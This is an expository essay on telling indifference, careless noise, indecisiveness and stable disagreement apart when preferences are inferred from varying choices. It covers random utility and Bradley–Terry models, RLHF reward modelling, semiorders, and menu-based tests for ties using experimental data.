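# Telling indifference from noise when preferences are inferred from variable human choices

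## Why choices vary and why the cause matters

Preference inference means working out what people want from the choices they make. Economists use it to estimate how much people value goods, and AI developers use it to train chatbots on human comparisons of possible answers. It would be straightforward if people chose consistently, but they often don't. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, note that the same person will often choose differently in apparently identical situations, even within a short time. Members of a group also choose differently between the same two options. Some of this variation comes from slips and guesses, and some from what people value or from their lack of a settled view. Much of the difficulty of inferring preferences is in telling these causes apart.

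### An even split

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two possible replies. Answer A bluntly tells the user that they will be fine and should practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Answer B is warmer. It acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick run-through and choosing the one or two points that matter most, and gives the user permission to rest. A developer shows both answers to 100 people, who must each pick one and cannot report a tie (a forced choice). Fifty pick A and fifty pick B.

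Very different groups of people could produce that result. In one, everybody is indifferent, meaning that they value the two answers equally. An indifferent person who clicks on whichever answer is nearer the cursor isn't making a mistake by their own standards. Ok and Tserenjigmid treat the indifferent chooser as a standard rational agent whose complete ranking of the options has a tie at the top.

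In another group, everybody clicks without reading. Their choices are noise, which is variation that comes from slips, misperception, guessing or anything else other than the chooser's values. These people might well have a preference, even a unanimous one, but the recorded choices would not show it. When only some people are careless, the preference still shows but looks weaker than it is. If all 100 would prefer B on a careful reading but 80 of them click at random, B gets about 60 votes and looks only slightly better than A. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which an annotator (a person paid or recruited to judge AI outputs) rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale on three occasions. The paper classes this as a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question.

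A third possibility is that everybody reads both answers carefully and still cannot rank them. A person may find A more useful and B kinder, and have no settled view of how much usefulness a given amount of kindness is worth. This is indecisiveness, also called incomparability, and it is easy to confuse with indifference because both can lead to a random choice. The standard way to separate them is to improve one option slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the careers were not equal to begin with. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument, and it also applies to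 the chatbot's answers. If one clumsy phrase in answer A is fixed, an indifferent person now has a reason to pick A, while an indecisive person is probably as torn as before.

Some critics of the argument hold that such options do have a ranking, but people don't know enough to see it. John Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness in the words "better than", and Ruth Chang proposes that the options stand in a fourth relation, "on a par", in addition to better, worse and equal. Most of this dispute is about what the options are worth, and a person can lack a ranking of them whichever side is right. But the objection about missing knowledge matters in practice, because if an annotator hesitates only for lack of information, supplying that information should lead them to a preference.

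Finally, fifty people may firmly want A and the other fifty firmly want B. Those who like the blunt answer find the sympathy condescending, and those who like the warm one find the bluntness cold. No one chose by mistake or hesitated. This is persistent disagreement, in which different people hold different stable preferences over the same pair.

Real groups are probably mixtures. Thirty people firmly for A, thirty firmly for B and forty indifferent people clicking at random would also come out near fifty-fifty. Ok and Tserenjigmid add another cause, experimentation, where a person knows what they like best but sometimes tries something else, and they also mention fluctuating tastes and patchy attention. Fluctuating tastes are hard to classify, because a person who wants bluntness on Monday and comfort on Friday has made no mistake on either day but has no stable preference to infer.

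### One person or many

Indifference, carelessness and indecisiveness can each make a single person's choices vary, whereas persistent disagreement exists only between people. Asking the same 100 people the same question a week later can therefore distinguish persistent disagreement from the other three causes. About fifty people will switch if they all click at random, whether from indifference, carelessness or indecision, but nobody will switch if they belong to two groups with firm, opposing preferences. Comparing different people's answers can't reveal this difference, because two people drawn from the 100 will disagree about half the time in every case.

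*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) makes this contrast precise and proves that single anonymous answers cannot reveal it. The check separates firm camps from everything else, but it does not distinguish indifference, carelessness and indecisiveness from one another. It also depends on people answering afresh the second time, and someone who remembers last week's answer may repeat it just to seem consistent. An indifferent person who always picks the left-hand answer will also look firm if the layout stays the same.

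Stable disagreement between people can mislead too, because they may be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Suppose the developer had asked which of the two replies to the panicking user was more helpful. Annotators who read the word as "supportive" would pick B every time, and those who read it as "actionable" might pick A every time, even if they would all want the same reply for themselves. Repeating the question would not reveal that they had interpreted "helpful" differently.

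### What to do about a split

If all 100 people are indifferent, the developer has nothing to fix and can use whichever answer is shorter or cheaper to produce.

If people guessed carelessly, the developer needs cleaner labels (recorded judgments) from people with more time or more reason to read. Buying more labels of the same quality won't help when everybody is guessing, since ten thousand careless guesses also split about evenly. Indecisive people may have no ranking to report however long they take, so for them the developer has to change the question. The developer could ask about usefulness and kindness separately, say more about what the user needs, or let people answer that they can't rank the two options.

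Choices can also vary because people are split evenly between two firm, opposing preferences. The labels are then accurate and the question may be clear, but any single answer will displease half the people. More data will only confirm the split, so the developer can either serve different people differently or decide openly whose preference should prevail.

Saravanan and colleagues sort the remedies in much the same way, into removing noise, personalizing, and asking further questions or abstaining. They group ties, refusals, abstentions and incomparability together as cases for asking or abstaining. That grouping is too coarse for some purposes, since a person who truly regards two answers as equal has no further preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues start from the quality of the individual response. They would exclude or downweight answers that reflect no opinion, redesign questions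 on which people form a view on the spot, fix confusing tasks, and keep real preferences, including disagreements, as training data.

Mistaking indifference for preference can lead to a worse outcome even in a very small group. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, imagines three neighbours voting on whether their community should plant trees or build a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each must name one project, Basel and Cora may both name the playground, which then wins by two votes to one. This result is worse for Anna than planting trees and no better for the other two. If Basel and Cora choose by coin flip, it happens one time in four. If they could have named both projects, the trees would have won.

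Ties like theirs are not rare. Gerasimou let 138 laboratory subjects choose as many items as they liked from menus made from six pairs of gift cards. The choices of 100 subjects came reasonably close to a consistent ranking, and for 83 of them the best-fitting ranking contained at least one tie. The gift cards were all popular and worth the same amount, so other goods might well produce fewer ties.

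### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Economists describe preferences with utility, a number for how much a person values an option. A person prefers the option with higher utility and is indifferent between options with equal utility. No single set of these numbers can describe an indecisive person, because any two utilities are either equal, which implies indifference, or unequal, which implies a preference. A random utility model allows for varying choices by adding a random term to each option's fixed utility and assuming that the person takes the option with the higher total.

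The version that matters most for AI is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference. The formula can also be used in reverse to infer scores from votes. If the only data are fifty votes for each answer, the result is r(A) = r(B), whether the voters were indifferent, careless, torn or firmly opposed to one another.

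Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this formula. In Lambert's outline, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with weight λ keeps the language model close to its starting point. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

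In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that the approach assumes annotators are interchangeable and their conflicting choices are noisy observations of one common truth. They grant that it has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. Equal scores for the two replies to the panicking user would be right if every annotator were indifferent, but would hide disagreement if annotators were split into two firm camps, each thinking a different reply was clearly worse.

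Such cases may now be fairly central to RLHF. According to Lambert, RLHF has become one part of a longer training process, in which tasks with checkable answers have their own form of reinforcement learning and human comparisons mostly shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Ties and differences in taste are likely to be common when people judge such qualities.

### An early warning

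*Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) lists five ways of dealing with a person who chooses inconsistently. A theorist can call every deviation an error, or say that the options were not really the same, since a dollar now differs from a dollar in ten minutes. A theorist can also settle the cause by definition and read every inconsistency as indifference, so that anyone who picks *a* over *b* and soon afterwards *b* over *a* must value them equally. Another approach defines indifference by frequency, as Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee did in an earlier experiment when they counted a subject as indifferent if the subject chose each option half the time. Davidson and Marschak preferred to build choice probabilities into the axioms of the theory.

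They warned that the shortcut "would probably make indifference all-pervasive". Most people reverse themselves now and then, and under this rule a single reversal creates a tie. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe a chooser who takes x over y 99% of the time. The rule treats this person as indifferent between x and y, although it is far more plausible that the person prefers x and occasionally slips or has a change of mood. Mosteller and Nogee's rule avoids that mistake, but it would still count a person who guesses at random as indifferent.

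More than sixty years later, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, quoted the warning and tested how far it holds. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of money lotteries, five times each, without feedback. People could decline to choose, at a small expected cost. The researchers then applied the generous reading, treating everything a person chose from a menu on any of the five occasions as equally good. On that reading, 80 people (26%) followed a single stable ranking through all 75 decisions, 46 of them only because the ranking could contain ties.

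More than 70% of the subjects still contradicted themselves by never choosing a certain option over a rival at one menu but sometimes doing so at another that offered the same two. So indifference was not all-pervasive once ties had to be consistent across menus. With a single pair, like the two replies to the panicking user, a tie can't be checked against choices from other menus, and the warning applies in full. Even for the 80 people whose ties were consistent, indifference was not the only possible explanation. The choices of 65 of them also met the conditions that Dohmen and Gerasimou used to test for random utility, under which a change in the random term can reverse a choice without a tie.

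## How random utility models represent equal value and error

Davidson and Marschak built choice probabilities into their theory of preference thirty years after psychologists had begun doing something similar. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings, using only people's comparisons of one specimen with another. His model has the same structure as the Bradley–Terry formula that developers now fit to comparisons of chatbot answers.

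### From fluctuating impressions to a formula

Thurstone inferred from people contradicting themselves when they judge the same pair twice that a specimen doesn't make the same impression each time somebody looks at it. The most common impression marks the specimen's place on the scale, and the others scatter around it, more widely when the specimen is ambiguous. In each comparison the person picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment.

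The same reasoning applies to the two replies to the panicking user. Let u(A) and u(B) be their fixed utilities for one person, and let e(A) and e(B) be the random terms on a given occasion. The person picks A when

u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B).

A person picks A when e(B) − e(A) < Δu, where Δu is the utility difference u(A) − u(B). The probability of picking A is the probability that this inequality holds, and calculating it requires an assumption about how the random terms e(A) and e(B) are distributed.

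Thurstone used the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In the simplest of his five cases, the random terms are uncorrelated and all have the same standard deviation s. Their difference then has standard deviation s√2, and

P(A) = Φ(Δu / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If A's utility is one standard deviation above B's, the person picks A about 76% of the time.

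The logistic version uses the Gumbel distribution instead, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x/s)). Here s measures the spread. Take s = 1, and suppose that e(A) happens to equal x. A then wins if e(B) is below Δu + x, which has probability exp(−e^(−Δu − x)). Averaging over all values of x, with the substitution t = e^(−x), gives

P(A) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e^(−Δu))) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δu)) = σ(Δu).

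For any other spread only the ratio Δu/s matters, so

P(A) = σ(βΔu), with β = 1/s.

This is the Bradley–Terry model with scores r = βu, where β is the choice precision. When β is large, even a small advantage in utility decides the choice. When β is 0, the person picks at random whatever the utilities are.

Choosing between the normal and logistic distributions makes little practical difference, because their curves stay within about one percentage point of each other once their scales match. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) gives a reason to use the logistic distribution by default. For given average scores, it has the highest entropy, which roughly means that it adds the least structure beyond those averages.

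*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) lists three common interpretations of the random term: misperception of the options, temporary changes in taste, and differences between people that the researcher can't observe. Only misperception is noise. The formula is the same in all three cases, but the fitted utility may describe either one person's preferences or a population average.

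Thurstone saw some of this difficulty. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* he pointed out that judgments of psychological values have no objective test of correctness, so the data are only proportions of similar judgments. He also extended his model from one observer to a group whose members each judge a pair once. He thought this was safe for practical purposes as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about certain features of the specimens. A group in which some members want bluntness and others want sympathy is split in this way.

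### One percentage, several explanations

Suppose someone compares the two replies many times and picks A 55% of the time. This could be because Δu = 0.2 and β = 1, since σ(0.2) is about 0.55, or because Δu = 2 and β = 0.1, since βΔu is still 0.2. In the first case, the person barely prefers A and chooses fairly carefully. In the second, the preference is ten times as strong but the person chooses much less carefully. A developer who ignored the preference would do this person little harm in the first case but much more in the second.

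Adding more pairs doesn't solve this, because multiplying every utility by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every choice probability the same. But with several pairs, one can estimate the relative sizes of the utility gaps. If the person picks A over B 55% of the time and A over C 73% of the time, then βΔu is about 0.2 for A and B and about 1 for A and C. Assuming β is the same for both pairs, the gap between A and C is about five times as large as the gap between A and B.

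Researchers therefore have to fix the scale by convention. Thurstone used the spread of the impressions as his unit of measurement. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which infers how much weight a user gives to several qualities of an answer, fixes the scale by requiring the weights to add up to one. If the comparisons vary enough in all of these qualities, this rule gives a unique set of weights and a unique "temperature", the inverse of precision. A different convention would give a different temperature for the same choices. So if one user's fitted precision is twice another's, the first user may be more careful, or may care more about the differences between answers.

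Carelessness can also take a form that has nothing to do with utility differences. In a tremble model, the person picks at random with some probability t and otherwise picks the better option without fail. If A is better, then

P(A) = (1 − t) + t/2 = 1 − t/2.

With t = 0.9 this is again 55%. The arithmetic is the same as for the group in which 80 of 100 people clicked at random and answer B got about 60 votes, except that here one person is careless some of the time. For a single pair, a tremble and a utility error can fit the choice rate equally well.

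### What happens as the gap grows

The two kinds of error are easier to tell apart when the options differ more in value. A utility error can easily reverse a small difference but only rarely a large one, while a tremble is equally likely whatever the difference. The table gives the probability of choosing the better option under each model and under a mixture of the two.

| Utility gap Δu | Utility errors, β = 1 | Tremble, random 90% of the time | Utility errors, β = 1, plus random 10% of the time |
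|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| 1 | 73% | 55% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 55% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% | 94% |

Nobody can observe the utility gap directly, but a chain of comparisons can distinguish the logistic model from the tremble model. Suppose a person picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. The logistic model therefore predicts that the person will pick A over C 88% of the time, while the tremble model predicts 73% again.

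Much evidence shows that errors become less frequent as the gap grows. People judge two stimuli more accurately when they differ more, for example in brightness or loudness, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. Mosteller and Nogee found the same pattern in choices about bets. They estimated each subject's utilities from the bets that the subject accepted about half the time. In the remaining choices, subjects chose the higher-utility option more often when its advantage was larger.

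But errors may not shrink to zero, since people can press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) therefore allowed for both kinds of error. They showed people pairs of short clips of an AI agent's behaviour and fitted a reward function with the logistic rule, but assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, so one absurd answer can't push the fitted rewards to extremes. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues (2022) note that the earlier paper doesn't justify the 10% figure, and they estimate the share of random answers from the data instead. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated human teachers, includes both a precision β and a probability of flipping the answer. A 5% chance of a flip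 is equivalent to a 10% chance of answering at random, because half of the random answers match the one the person would otherwise have given.

All of this assumes that β is the same for every pair, which may be false. Two replies that differ in a single phrase are easier to compare than two that differ in length, tone and content. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that if difficulty varies from pair to pair, choices between two options can't identify it without further assumptions, though they can sometimes show which of two pairs is harder. Suppose a person picks A over B 80% of the time, A over C 65% and B over C 55%. These rates rank A above B and B above C, so A must be further in value from C than from B. Yet the person chooses less consistently between A and C than between A and B, so A and C must be harder to compare. The paper credits the general form of this result to He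 and Natenzon.

### When tastes themselves fluctuate

In utility-error and tremble models, a person has one fixed set of utilities and makes mistakes. In a random-taste model (economists usually say "random preference"), the utilities change from one occasion to the next, so choices can vary without any mistakes. Suppose answer A is one unit more useful than B, B is one unit kinder, and the person gives kindness a weight w relative to usefulness. The person picks A whenever w is below 1. If w varies with the person's mood, they pick A as often as w is below 1.

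This model differs from the others in its prediction for pairs in which one option is better in every respect. Let A+ be answer A with one clumsy phrase fixed, which makes it slightly more useful and slightly kinder. A+ then has the higher utility for every positive w, so the model predicts that the person always picks it over A. If the fix is worth 0.1 and β is 1, a utility-error model predicts that the person picks A+ only about 52% of the time. In a tremble model the rate depends only on t, and it is 95% when t = 0.1.

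Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, ran this kind of test by asking people to choose between the same pairs of lotteries twice. In some pairs, one lottery was clearly worse, because it offered no better chance of reaching any prize level and a lower chance of reaching at least one. The constant-error model, a version of the tremble, generally did badly. The utility-error model predicted that people would choose the worse lottery more often than they did. The random-taste model was closer but couldn't explain why people sometimes, though rarely, chose the worse lottery.

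An obvious fix is to add a small tremble to the random-taste model. *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) compared the three approaches and found that this combination fitted best. The data came from two samples of 46 people, each of whom made 90 choices between pairs of gambles. Trembles became rarer as people gained experience, as expected if they are lapses and not preferences. However, the samples were small, and it is easy to see when one gamble is worse than another in every respect. A reader comparing two long chatbot answers can easily miss that one is better in every respect, so utility errors are probably more common there.

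These comparisons also depend on what the researcher assumes about the random term. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues stress that researchers can infer nothing about preferences from choices alone without some assumption about the term's distribution, and that with the right assumption they can "learn" anything. If the errors are asymmetric enough, the option a person picks more often may have the lower utility. They cite a data set on which the standard theory of risky choice did worse than its rivals when the noise had to be equally large for all pairs of options, but no worse when it could vary between pairs.

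### Why the standard model has no ties

Suppose now that a third button lets the person report that the two replies are equal. In the standard model, nobody would ever press it. The person would press it only if u(A) + e(A) exactly equalled u(B) + e(B), which means that e(B) − e(A) must equal Δu. With a continuous distribution such as the normal or the Gumbel, the probability of this is zero. This is true even if the fixed utilities are identical, because the random terms will still make one reply's total higher, however slightly, and the person will pick that reply.

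A random utility model can represent indifference as equal fixed utilities, which produce a 50% choice rate in a forced choice between two options. But the model assigns zero probability to a person *reporting* indifference, so anyone who fits it to data with even one reported tie must discard the tie, split it between the options or change the formula. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, describe indifference in these models as "thin" because an arbitrarily small change in utility destroys it. Yet most people in their experiment on judging line lengths reported a tie at least once.

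Thurstone intended his law for experiments that did not allow "equal" judgments. The law assumes that a person notices every difference between two impressions, however small, which he conceded was probably not quite right.

### A row of coffee cups

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, started from that possibility. His example is a long row of cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, and each cup after it has one gram more than the last, up to a cup that is extremely sweet. Almost everyone would be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups because they couldn't taste the difference, but they would certainly not be indifferent between the first cup and the final one.

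Ordinary utility theory can't allow this because it assumes that indifference is transitive. If a person is indifferent between each cup in the row and the next, they must also be indifferent between the first cup and the last. Luce dropped the assumption and introduced a threshold δ, the just-noticeable difference. In the simplest version, a person prefers a to b only if u(a) > u(b) + δ, and is indifferent if the utilities are within δ of each other. A preference relation of this kind is called a semiorder.

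Suppose a person likes coffee unsweetened, each gram of sugar lowers the utility by 1, and δ is 1.5. This person is indifferent between 0 and 1 gram and between 1 and 2 grams, but prefers 0 grams to 2. Indifference now covers a range of utilities, so a small improvement to one option needn't create a preference for it.

Dziewulski (2016), in *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference*, argues that this apparent indifference may only show that the person can't tell the cups apart. A third cup can reveal the hidden preference. The person prefers 0 grams to 2 but is indifferent between 1 gram and 2, so 0 grams must be better than 1, even though a direct comparison would never show it. Ok and Tserenjigmid, by contrast, count two options as indifferent only if the difference between them is unnoticeable and every third option that is noticeably different from one is noticeably different from the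 other. The cups with 0 grams and 1 gram fail this test, because the 2-gram cup is noticeably different from the 0-gram cup but not from the 1-gram cup. Since the person has no strict preference between the 0-gram and 1-gram cups, Ok and Tserenjigmid would call this indecisiveness. Dziewulski's reading seems more natural for coffee, where the person lacks a fine enough palate. For the two replies to the panicking user, indecisiveness may be the better description, because a person can see how they differ and still not know which is better.

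Dziewulski also estimated thresholds from the supermarket purchases of 494 households, 396 of which made purchases inconsistent with exact utility maximization. For the median household among these 396, a threshold of about 7% in the size of a basket of goods was enough to account for the inconsistencies. This probably overestimates the differences shoppers fail to notice, since the method attributes every inconsistency to the threshold and some must come from changing tastes or mistakes.

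Luce's 1956 theory has no rule for how people choose when they are forced to pick between options whose difference is below the threshold. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, contrasts it with a theory that Luce published three years later, in which people choose each option with a probability proportional to its value. That is the logistic rule again, with e^u as the value, and it always leaves even a terrible option some chance of being chosen. In Horan's combination of the two theories, a person first rules out any option that is noticeably worse than another, and then chooses among the rest with probabilities proportional to their values. People in this model make ordinary utility errors when the gap is small but no errors when it is large.

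### What a 50% choice rate means

Suppose one person compares the two replies many times and picks each exactly half the time. With utility errors, this means that βΔu = 0, so either the replies are equally good for this person (Δu = 0) or the person's choices have no precision (β = 0). If the same person usually picks the better answer in other pairs, β isn't zero for those pairs, so if β is the same for all pairs, the two replies must have equal utility. Real data support a weaker conclusion, because a hundred answers that split evenly are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 40% and 60%, and so with a βΔu between about −0.4 and 0.4. If β is small, that range includes quite strong preferences.

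In a tremble model, a 50% rate means equal utility or random answers on every occasion. The rate is more informative here because even the slightest preference has a large effect. If a person trembles 10% of the time, they will pick the better reply 95% of the time however small its advantage, so a weak preference would not produce a rate near 50%. However, the model doesn't specify what an indifferent person does when not trembling. Someone who always takes the left-hand reply when the two are equal could produce almost any rate, depending on how often each reply appears on the left.

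In a random-taste model, a 50% choice rate means only that the person's tastes favour each reply on half of the occasions. The person may have had a strong preference every time, in which case Mosteller and Nogee's rule of reading 50% as indifference gives the wrong answer.

In a semiorder, a person who notices a difference between two replies always picks the better one, so a 50% rate means that any difference is below the threshold. A 70% rate is just as compatible with such a difference, so 50% doesn't show that the replies are exactly equal. In Horan's combined model, people choose in proportion to value when the difference is below the threshold, so a 50% rate does mean equal value.

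If the 50% comes from a hundred people who each answer once, the random-taste model can also represent the even split as persistent disagreement. The weight on kindness may differ from person to person but stay the same for each person from day to day.

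## Testing for indifference with choices from several menus

When a person picks replies A and B equally often, that alone can't show whether they value them equally. Their other choices can help, because someone who values A and B equally should also treat them alike when a third reply is available. Ok and Tserenjigmid built a test on this idea. It uses choices from several menus, or sets of options from which the person picks one. The test considers only whether the person ever picks an option from a given menu, not how often, and it needs no assumption about the distribution of random terms.

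### One ranking for every menu

Ok and Tserenjigmid call choices "induced by indifference" if a single ranking, with ties allowed, accounts for all of them. The ranking must be complete, so any two options are either ranked or tied. It must also be transitive, for ties as well as for preferences. Writing P(x, S) for the probability that the person picks x from menu S, the condition is

P(x, S) > 0 exactly when no option in S ranks above x.

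The person therefore sometimes picks each of the top options and never picks anything else. They can pick the top options equally often or pick one much more often than the others.

If such a ranking exists, it is unique, and choices from pairs are enough to find it. Option x ranks above y if the person always picks x from the pair, and the two are tied if the person sometimes picks each. Larger menus then show whether the ranking holds up. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that it does exactly when the choices meet two conditions:

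- The stochastic Chernoff axiom concerns shrinking menus. If the person ever picks x from a large menu, they must sometimes pick it from any smaller menu that still contains it.
- The stochastic β-axiom concerns growing ones. Suppose the person sometimes picks x over y when offered just those two, and sometimes picks y from a larger menu that also contains x. Then they must sometimes pick x from the larger menu as well.

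Three imaginary people from the paper show what the test can and can't do. Each chooses among x, y and z.

| Menu | Even split | Lopsided split | Two even splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | x 50%, y 50% | x 99%, y 1% | x 50%, y 50% |
| x or z | x always | x always | x 50%, z 50% |
| y or z | y always | y always | y always |
| x, y or z | x 50%, y 50% | x 99%, y 1% | x 50%, y 50% |

The person with the even split passes the test, which is a sensible result. Their choices from pairs imply that x and y rank equally and both rank above z, and they pick only x or y from the full menu.

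The person with the lopsided split also passes, and gets the same ranking, because a 1% chance of picking y counts the same as a 50% chance. Yet the rare picks of y are more plausibly slips. The extra menus don't help identify them as slips, because they occur at the same rate in the full menu.

The person with two even splits fails. Their choices from pairs imply that x ties with y and with z, so y and z should also tie, but the person always picks y over z. Because they sometimes pick z over x and sometimes pick x from the full menu, the β-axiom requires that they sometimes pick z from the full menu as well, but they never do.

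Failing the test therefore rules out indifference as the only source of variation, but passing doesn't establish it. Ok and Tserenjigmid stress that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and that anyone with some chance of picking every option from every menu passes trivially, including everyone who follows the logistic rule. Suppose three replies have utilities of 0, 2 and 5 and the person's precision β is 1. They pick the best reply over the worst 99% of the time, but no reply's chance is ever zero, so the test treats all three as tied. The test is thus weakest for the kind of chooser that the Bradley–Terry model describes. Noise can also make someone pass who should fail, as happens if the person with two even splits occasionally picks z from the other menus by mistake.

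### Separating ties from indecision

The person with two even splits may be unable to compare x with the other options. To allow for this, Ok and Tserenjigmid drop the requirement that the ranking be complete. The person then picks from the options that nothing else on the menu beats, even if those options can't be compared with one another.

Under this relaxation, x still ranks above y if the person always picks x over y. But if they sometimes pick each, the two could be tied or incomparable, and both readings predict the same choices. Ok and Tserenjigmid distinguish the two cases with a rule that Eliaz and Ok proposed in 2006. It treats x and y as tied only if every third option that beats one also beats the other, and every third option that loses to one also loses to the other. Otherwise, it treats them as incomparable.

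For the person with two even splits, x and y fail this requirement because y always beats z and x doesn't. Options x and z fail it too, because y always beats z but doesn't always beat x. So the person is indecisive between x and each of the other options, but sure that y is better than z.

The two replies to the panicking user can produce this pattern. Let x be the warm reply B, z the blunt reply A, and y the reply A+, which is A with its clumsy phrase fixed. The person always chooses A+ over A but is torn between B and either version of the blunt reply. This restates the small improvement argument entirely in terms of choices.

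A weaker condition replaces the β-axiom here. If, in pairs, the person sometimes picks an option over *every* option they ever pick from a large menu containing it, they must sometimes pick it from that menu too. They never pick reply A over A+, so it is no longer a contradiction that they never pick A from all three.

What the method can reveal depends on which third options the person sees. Suppose the developer adds a reply of pure gibberish instead of A+. The person always chooses both A and B over the gibberish, so the rule counts A and B as tied, even if the person is as torn between them as before. Gerasimou makes the general point that the distinction is not robust, since any choices that fit this model with some ties fit it equally well with every tie replaced by indecision. The rule counts the person as undecided only when they visibly treat the two options differently, so a finding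 of indifference just means that no such difference has appeared yet.

Even a finding of indecision depends on the person always noticing that A+ is better than A. If utility errors sometimes lead them to choose A over A+, every option again has a positive chance of being chosen, and all three appear tied. Limited discrimination can also look like indecision, as with the coffee drinker who notices a difference of two grams of sugar but not one.

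Choices from several menus can sometimes reveal fluctuating tastes. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe a person with two possible rankings that place the same option in the middle. Suppose a third reply, C, is a compromise between blunt and warm. On some days the person ranks the replies A, C, B, and on others B, C, A. They pick C over A on warm days and C over B on blunt days, but they never pick C from all three because A or B always ranks above it. This breaks even the weaker condition, so neither a fixed ranking with ties nor a fixed incomplete ranking can explain the choices. A hundred people split into two groups, each with one of these rankings fixed, would produce the same pattern when their choices are pooled. But if the third reply is A+ instead of C, the same fluctuating tastes look just like indecision.

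### Using the order of the frequencies

The tests so far discard most of the data by treating choice frequencies of 1% and 99% alike. Ok and Tserenjigmid's test for experimentation uses more of it. It assumes that someone with a complete ranking who experiments will try worse options less often, so the option they pick most often from a menu must be one of the best on it. If they pick one option more often than another in every menu where the second is ever picked, the first must rank higher.

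Under this test, the person with the lopsided split now counts as preferring x to y, which matches common sense. For logistic choosers, the test recovers the order of their utilities and gives a tie only when two utilities are equal.

It can also reject choices that pass the indifference test trivially. Suppose someone splits evenly between x and y and evenly between x and z, but picks y over z 60% of the time, and also picks y more often than z from the full menu. Each option is sometimes chosen from every menu that contains it, so the choices pass the indifference test. Under experimentation, the even splits mean x ranks equal to both y and z, so y and z must also rank equal. But the person picks y more often than z whenever both are available, which means y ranks higher, so no ranking fits all the choices.

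The test shows less than its name implies, because careless people whose errors follow the logistic rule pass as easily as curious ones. It is also hard to run, because it depends on whether a true rate is exactly 50%, and a person would have to answer the same question hundreds of times before researchers could distinguish 50% from 55% with much confidence.

### Letting people name several options

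A more direct approach lets people name every option they would be happy with. In Gerasimou's gift-card experiment, each subject saw 50 menus of two, three or four options, and each option was a pair of £10 gift cards.

The payments gave subjects a reason to answer carefully. At the end, a random draw selected one of the 50 menus. A subject who had named every bundle on it received one of them at random and £2.40. A subject who had named only some of the bundles chose again, and received £2.40 if the new choice was one they had named before, or £1.20 if it wasn't. Subjects who named everything therefore risked getting a bundle they liked less than others on the menu, unless they were indifferent among them all.

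A computer searched all 4,683 possible rankings of the six bundles, including those with ties, for the one that contradicted the fewest of each person's choices. On average, about 11 of a subject's 50 choices contradicted their best ranking, while none of 10,000 simulated random choosers had fewer than 25 such choices. Gerasimou counted a ranking as reasonably close if it contradicted no more than 15 choices, which is a fairly generous limit. The 100 subjects who met it had more than three ties in their rankings on average.

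The raw counts suggest that some of these ties weren't real. Subjects named both bundles in 16% of menus of two, but exactly two bundles in 47% of menus of three and all three in a further 7%. If each subject had followed a single ranking throughout, the three pairs in a menu of three would have included about 0.49 ties on average. Menus with all three bundles tied would have accounted for about 0.2 of these, so at most 29% of menus could have had a two-way tie at the top, compared with the 47% observed.

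The payment rule may be part of the reason. In a menu of two, a subject who named both bundles had to accept one at random. In a menu of three, a subject could name a favourite and a runner-up, and still take the favourite at the end with the full £2.40. Gerasimou acknowledges this gap but argues that naming an inferior bundle takes time and brings no benefit. That is true for subjects with settled preferences, but those who suspected they might change their mind could name a second bundle to avoid losing £1.20 if they did.

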